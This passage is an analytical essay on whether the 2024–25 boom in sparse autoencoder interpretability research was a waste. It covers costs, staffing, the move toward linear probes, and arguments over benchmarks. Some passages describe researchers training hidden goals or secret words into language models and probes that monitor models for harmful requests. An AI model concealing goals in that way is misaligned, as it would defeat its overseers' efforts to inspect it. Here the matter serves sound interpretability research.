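Concentrating on one method at a time can also produce answers sooner. Suppose a field has 100 people and five promising methods, and finding out whether each one works takes 100 person-years. If the people divide evenly, they get all five answers after five years. If they all work on one method at a time, they get an answer every year. The answers then arrive after three years on average, and none arrives later than it would with an even split. This assumes that 100 people can divide the work perfectly, which is optimistic, and Kitcher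 notes that too many people on one problem can hinder the work.

The SAE record partly supports this argument. DeepMind probably would not have paid to train Gemma Scope if few people had wanted it, and the release let small teams run the decisive tests without training their own SAEs. However, a field learns quickly whether a method works only if some of its members are trying to find out. Most of those who spent 2024 improving reconstruction did not help answer that question, although linear probes were already available as a baseline to test SAEs against.

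Shared tools and copying can both lead many researchers to the same method, but researchers should respond differently to bad news in each case. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when people gain directly from doing what others do, each new member makes the habit harder to dislodge. A cascade of copying doesn't get stronger as it grows, so a little public news can end it. The bad results of 2025 should therefore have changed researchers' behaviour only slightly if they used SAEs because the shared tools were good, but use should have collapsed if they were copying each other.

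Among interpretability researchers who talk to one another on forums, opinion of SAEs changed quickly, but published research on SAEs does not seem to have shrunk. Some of the later authors may be newcomers copying an older fashion. Still, if people keep using a method after its best-known supporters have publicly lost faith in it, they probably have a reason besides imitation, even if it is only that a free library and a million labelled latents are available.

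## Was the effort wasted? The arguments on each side

Critics and defenders of the SAE boom agree that SAEs lost most comparisons with simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, and that SAEs have some other uses. They disagree about whether so many people had to spend so long finding this out.

### A weak bet or a long shot worth taking

Christopher Potts argues that the effort was wasted because researchers in 2024 should have acted like careful gamblers and spread their bets across several methods. He accepts that a strong enough theoretical argument can justify a large investment before any experiment has succeeded, but he thinks the argument for SAEs had two obvious gaps. Forcing an SAE to use few latents makes it lose information, and even an SAE that lost nothing would not show that its list of latents was the only possible one. He says SAEs also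 had no record of success to make up for such a shaky argument.

He also thinks the alternatives were cheap, since a group could often train thousands or even millions of small labelled classifiers for less than the cost of one large SAE. Anthropic presented Golden Gate Claude as a success without comparing it with a simple prompt. Potts's group later made that comparison with AxBench, which it built in a few months on a very small budget.

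Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, defended the work on SAEs in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He had thought that SAEs might transform the field, and that this possibility alone justified a lot of effort. He still believes it was right to find out how far the ambitious version of interpretability could go, although it hasn't worked out very well. Smith and colleagues had likewise written that the hope of transforming the field was the best justification for the effort.

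To illustrate this reasoning with invented numbers, say a complete success would be worth 100 units and an ordinary method reliably produces 5. If SAEs have a 10 per cent chance of complete success, they are worth 10 on average, more than the ordinary method. If failed tests then cut the chance to 3 per cent, SAEs are worth 3, less than the ordinary method, and researchers should switch. Someone could therefore have joined in 2024 and left in 2025 without making a mistake either time.

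But nobody could measure the 10 per cent figure. At 4 per cent the bet would have been bad from the start, and a large enough imagined prize can justify almost any method. The example also doesn't show how many people should take the bet, which is what Potts objects to.

DeepMind's team also argued that researchers often can't tell a fixable flaw from a fundamental one until they try to fix it. Matryoshka SAEs, with a fairly small change to the loss, greatly reduced absorption, the fault that stops a latent for words starting with S from responding to *short*. One might have expected that fault to be permanent, because it follows directly from rewarding sparsity. But nobody has established why sparse probes did badly on unfamiliar harmful requests, and years of further work might or might not fix that.

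This is a good reason to have some people working on each flaw, but a weaker one for delaying tests of whether the flaws matter. By December 2025, DeepMind's team had concluded that it should have tested SAEs on practical tasks from the start. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many people should have tried SAEs, and how soon someone should have checked the results, than about whether to try them.

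### What it cost

Potts estimates that renting the computing power to train Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. He starts from DeepMind's statement that the training took over 20 per cent as much computing as GPT-3, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations. A chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 175,000 hours, at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of running Gemma 2 to produce the activations and of storing them, and Potts suspects he assumed too fast a chip. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda recalled using about as much computing as GPT-3, which would make the cost roughly five times larger. He was speaking from memory, so the published figure is probably more reliable.

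The cost of people's time is harder to estimate. At MATS, about 44 per cent of the 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 worked on interpretability. Those 28 people worked for ten weeks, a little over five person-years in total. Rocket and colleagues give the scholars' grant as $30 an hour, so at 40 hours a week they received about $336,000, close to the top of Potts's range for Gemma Scope. Both figures are upper limits for SAE work in those ten weeks, because interpretability at MATS included much besides SAEs. But 36 scholars from the cohort also won places in a 16-week extension. If 44 per cent of them worked on interpretability too, that adds almost another five person-years.

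These amounts are small compared with spending across the field. *Sparse Coding* puts the number of full-time researchers on SAEs and related methods at 50 to 100. Assuming each costs $150,000 a year, which is low for the large companies, the total is $7.5 million to $15 million a year, at least twenty times Potts's estimate for Gemma Scope. Anthropic and OpenAI also spent unknown sums on computing, and Nanda thinks they went further than DeepMind in some of their papers.

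Although this is very little money for a technology company, the work occupied a lot of people by the standards of AI safety. MATS estimated in 2024 that there were about 500 technical safety researchers worldwide, so SAEs may have occupied between a tenth and a fifth of them, although the estimate of how many people worked on SAEs comes from a different year. If the boom was wasteful, it mostly wasted the time of people who were hard to replace.

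### What people could have known by mid-2024

Researchers were already discussing how SAEs compared with probes in December 2023, about two months after Anthropic's first SAE paper. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda debated the field's prospects with two sceptics, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who wanted researchers to use the field's methods for something practical and compare the results with those of other methods. When someone suggested watching a model for neurons related to murder and deception, the reply was that training a probe would be more effective. Another participant agreed that a probe was the obvious thing to try first, but would have trusted an SAE feature somewhat more.

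The sceptics also questioned the hope of explaining a model almost completely. By their rough calculation, an explanation that captured less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would predict text no better than GPT-3.5. Whatever made GPT-4 more dangerous than its predecessor might then lie in the unexplained part. Nanda found this point compelling, though he doubted that interpretability needed to reach 99 per cent to be useful. He was already fairly pessimistic about enumerative safety, the plan to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. His early pessimism weakens the claim that people needed the whole of 2024 to see how remote the most ambitious goal was.

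A commenter on the dialogue made a more basic objection, using an imaginary network that draws animals. Its later layers compute with fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and tail length. These quantities are not sparse, because every drawing has a size and a furriness. An SAE would probably instead find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", which are sparse because each animal appears in only a few drawings. People could easily interpret those latents, but they would not be the quantities the network computes with.

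Another commenter replied that a language model does a huge number of tasks, but roughly one at a time. The quantities for drawing animals would then be inactive whenever the model was writing Latin, so an SAE might still find them. Both arguments are reasonable, and only experiments could show which better describes a real model.

Early experiments could also mislead. A third commenter had trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. The latents looked much worse than those from the trained model, which was reassuring. Heap and colleagues later found that in much larger models, the standard automated scores barely differed between the trained and randomized versions. A careful researcher who ran this control on a small model in 2023 would have become more confident in SAEs.

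Potts was correct to say in August 2024 that there was no record of empirical success, but there was hardly any record of failure either. Anthropic could have compared SAEs with simpler tools on Claude 3 Sonnet in May. Outsiders did not have SAEs for every layer of a reasonably capable model until DeepMind released Gemma Scope that summer. Researchers in mid-2024 could know that nobody had checked whether SAEs beat simpler tools, and a few could have checked, but they could not know the answer. The DeepMind team that ran one of the main tests predicted the result wrongly.

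### The tenth researcher and the fiftieth

Diminishing returns probably set in soonest in SAE design. Chanin points out that each new design was adopted after winning a small comparison, and that later researchers then built on the winner. Small gains add up if these comparisons are reliable, but if they are noisy, researchers build on designs that only looked better and discard some that were better.

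His audit of the standard SAE benchmarks suggests that they were very noisy. He scored a single SAE five times, changing only the random seed. One measure, which tests whether deleting 50 latents damages a chosen concept but not related ones, gave an average score of 0.094. Two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 on this measure before a researcher with one score for each could trust the ranking. The measures agreed moderately about which SAE was best when the designs were very different (a correlation of 0.44), but hardly at all for close variants of one design (0.08). A researcher who proposed a slightly better SAE in 2025 may have been unable to tell whether it was better.

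Some researchers who arrived late still added a lot. Chanin published his first SAE paper in September 2024, and Kantamneni and Engels, who led the test on 113 datasets, published theirs the following February. The fiftieth person to adjust the loss probably contributed much less than the tenth, but the first person to run a strong baseline contributed a great deal, even in a crowded field. Most of the surplus researchers were working on design, where progress was easy to report, while evaluation had too few people for most of 2024. Moving ten researchers from design to evaluation might have done more good than moving them out of SAEs.

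### What the effort left behind

Training an SAE is expensive but using it afterwards is cheap, so some of the money bought things that people still use, most clearly Gemma Scope. Smith and colleagues had expected their project to leave something useful even if SAEs failed, because a test that SAEs fail can be used to measure later progress. For instance, Farrell and colleagues' test of whether SAEs could remove dangerous knowledge from a model became part of SAEBench. However, Chanin's audit advises against using two other SAEBench measures, so one shouldn't value the tests left by this work too highly.

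SAEs also had at least one striking success. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and had several teams compete to find it. Only some teams could use an SAE. Most teams found the goal, and a team with an SAE won. One of its members, in New York, had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work, so those colleagues formed a separate team, which did less well.

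That contest tested SAEs on finding something unknown, the task that suits them best. But only a handful of teams took part, so differences in skill could have mattered as much as the tools. In a simpler version from a MATS project, researchers trained a model to hint at a secret word but never say it. SAEs recovered the word a decent fraction of the time, and so did methods that don't use the model's internals.

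People who learnt to do research by working on SAEs can now use those skills on other topics. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the first of the two 2023 papers, has since shown at Anthropic that probes can detect requests for help with biological weapons or cybercrime in the company's most advanced models. One MATS mentor said that becoming a good researcher partly takes hours of practice, even if some of them go into projects that fail. That is true, but people would also have got this practice from projects on other methods. The training counts in favour of SAEs only to the extent that they taught people more than the alternatives would have, perhaps because the tools were good and the experiments quick.

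The negative result is valuable too. DeepMind's team had not expected linear probes to do so well at detecting harmful requests, and it now sees them as a practical way to monitor models with little computation. Nanda calls himself a convert. But a team testing probes could have learnt this without training a single SAE. Only the lessons about how SAEs fail required building them, and those lessons are most useful to people who plan to build more SAEs or something similar.

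### What the same people would have done instead

In MATS's survey of its winter scholars, at most 37 per cent said they would have done alignment research without the programme, either alone or with another mentor. If the interpretability scholars were typical, their five person-years displaced only about two person-years of other alignment research. The figure is rough because scholars could give more than one answer and some of the others would probably have joined a similar fellowship. One scholar expected to do much the same research with less supervision, so some of those two person-years might have gone to the same topics anyway.

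By this reckoning, the field lost very little through the newcomers' work. But the survey was about what would have happened without MATS, while Potts's complaint is about what would have happened if the same people had studied something else. MATS could have kept its scholars, offices and grants and taught a different method, which would have made all five person-years available for other work. The survey is good evidence that the programme brought people into the field, but not that SAEs were a good use of their time.

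Supervision also took up mentors' time. Scholars received an average of three hours a week from their mentor, according to Rocket and colleagues. For 28 people over ten weeks, that is 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, though less if mentors met several scholars at once. Of the mentors, 95 per cent said that time spent on an additional scholar would come out of their own projects. Losing a few months of experienced researchers' time may have been worse than losing two years of the newcomers' time.

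It is also unclear whether the alternatives would have gone better. In the December 2023 dialogue, Nanda said he was trying to get MATS scholars to work on three questions: why models make things up, why they refuse particular requests, and why attempts to get around those refusals succeed. The sceptics liked these questions but thought them far harder than anything interpretability had yet managed. A more varied set of projects would also have included many failures. The argument for variety is that the projects would have failed in different ways, and that one success might have made up for the failures.

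### How long the correction took

Comparisons between SAEs and simpler tools began to appear in October 2024, ten months after the sceptics had asked for them, and DeepMind changed course in March 2025. This was quick compared with the reassessment of saliency maps and attention weights, but it seems slower given that a probe takes minutes to train.

If Anthropic had included strong baselines in its May 2024 paper and the field had reacted then, ten months earlier than it did, that would have freed about 40 to 80 person-years, assuming 50 to 100 people were working on SAEs. The actual figure would have been much smaller, because many researchers would have carried on, as they did after March 2025, and some of the work done in those ten months produced the SAEs that later tests relied on. Supporters could also have dismissed a single bad result by saying that the SAE was too small, whereas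 several failures on different tasks were much harder to explain away.

Some people at the time were prepared to wait. One reader who commented on *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper's criticism of the May 2024 paper, shared some of his concerns and said they would be more inclined to side with him if Anthropic did not make significant progress on evaluating its approach within a year. A one-year limit was a sensible way to give a new method time. Anthropic's comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones came five months after the paper, in October 2024.

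Nanda thinks the field has now "corrected a fair bit". He admits that he wrote DeepMind's announcement slightly provocatively to encourage this, and says that people often misread it as a claim that SAEs don't work. A more cautious announcement might have misled fewer people, but it might also have persuaded fewer to change course. A field that relies on one well-known person to correct it is influenced by that person's emphasis as well as by the evidence.

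### Remedies and their price

The most obvious remedy is to compare every new method with a strong baseline before many people adopt it. In this case that would have taken almost no effort. But new methods often lose at first, and anyone who had required neural networks to beat the alternatives immediately might have abandoned them. In 2025 Potts himself warned against dismissing whole areas of research, because he had seen neural networks, computer-generated language and reinforcement learning each go from unfashionable to central.

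The sceptics of 2023 had an answer to this. They were willing to support interpretability while it was still uncompetitive, much as a government might protect a young industry, provided that researchers eventually made the comparison. A field could go a little further and make the comparison at once, without requiring the new method to win, so that researchers would know how far behind it was and whether the gap was closing. Nanda thinks a method that will be useful in two years can probably do something useful now. People who disagree can always ask for another year, so, as he points out, no result could prove them wrong.

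Publishing more negative results would also help, and a forum post like DeepMind's is an easy way to do it. But a failure is often harder to interpret than a success. DeepMind's SAEs got better at detecting harmful requests after the team fine-tuned them on chatbot conversations. If the team had published before trying this, readers would have thought SAEs were worse than they were. A useful negative result takes nearly as much work as a positive one, and researchers usually get less credit for it.

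Programmes can limit how many places go to one line of research. MATS said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", and reasoned that the value of one more mentor depends on what the others are already working on. But such limits work only if there are enough good alternatives. When MATS looked for more AI governance mentors for its next two cohorts, it approached 25 researchers and seven expressed interest. A strict cap on interpretability could have left places empty or filled them with weaker projects.

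MATS also set its target for interpretability as a whole, so every interpretability scholar could still have chosen SAEs. A limit on SAEs alone would have required someone to decide whether transcoders counted. It would also have grouped students who designed new SAEs with students who tested them against probes, although the field had too many of the first and too few of the second.

### Can a young field use benchmarks?

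Benchmarks are the most disputed remedy. In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn, both at Anthropic, argued in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* that interpretability was too young to rely on numbers. Chris Olah had led much of the early research in the field. They compared interpretability with biology when people first saw cells through a microscope. Scientists could not have learned what to look for from statistics, because they could count cells only after someone had noticed that cells existed.

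They worried mainly that a single number hides most of what is going on. They described a common kind of paper in which researchers invent a metric, declare that it measures something important, and measure it rigorously without checking whether it tracks the thing that matters. Their own group had made this mistake with a new way of training sparse dictionaries, which looked promising on the metrics until someone examined the features.

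They proposed replacing statistics with a search for the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or a product of the instrument. The first drawings of cells pass this test even if the observer looked at hundreds of uninteresting things first. For the same reason, they think a hand-picked example can be good evidence.

Potts is sympathetic, but he thinks a field without benchmarks follows fashion. A newcomer with an odd idea can get a hearing by scoring well on a shared test. Without such a test, popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. Potts began his career in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky presented an influential approach in 1995 as a "program" and not yet a theory, and linguists joke that it still hasn't become one more than thirty years later.

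He admits to some sour grapes, since his own group usually needs a benchmark to be noticed, while Anthropic's ideas attract attention without one. He also accepts that benchmarks can keep people refining old ideas, but he sees no need to choose between benchmarks and new ideas. He says that if his group could build AxBench cheaply in a few months, Anthropic could produce a new version every week to suit new ideas and problems, without slowing down or noticing the expense.

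Olah and Jermyn support quantitative work where it is appropriate, but they want researchers to treat direct observation as equally important and to be suspicious of new metrics. They never mention benchmarks, and Potts overstates their position by reading the essay as a plea for freedom from benchmarks and fixed metrics. The history of SAEs supports their suspicion of new metrics, since researchers spent much of 2024 improving a reconstruction score that was a poor measure of usefulness.

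Their own test, however, does not vindicate the early evidence for SAEs. They warn that a pattern counts only if it could not have come from another source. Their example is saliency maps, where much of the structure may come from the picture. Much of the structure in readable SAE latents may likewise come from the text. Even a latent that passes the test, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent plausibly does, shows only that the model contains something real. Showing that an SAE is the best way to find or use it requires a comparison with other methods.

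Potts's remedy has limits too. A poor benchmark can guide researchers as badly as having none. Chanin found that none of SAEBench's measures of usefulness separated SAEs as clearly as reconstruction error did, so researchers who wanted a clear winner had a reason to keep using reconstruction error, even though it was the wrong score. Better benchmarks are possible but take work. One of SAEBench's probing tests uses five datasets, and another uses the 113 that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. When each SAE may use only one latent, two SAEs must differ by 0.035 on the smaller test for the difference to be reliable, but by only 0.004 on the larger one, which also fits its probes more carefully.

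Most existing benchmarks also test concepts that somebody has already named, which puts methods for discovery at a disadvantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda suggests building a series of models with increasingly hard-to-find secrets, like the hidden goal in Anthropic's contest, and letting people use any method to find them. Only the builders would know the secrets, so they could score the results, and the test would still reward unexpected discoveries. The sceptics of 2023 had already identified a problem with such models. Builders limited to simple training methods could produce a secret that is much easier to find than one that arose naturally, while builders with no limits could hide it in a way that defeats tools that would have worked on a real case.
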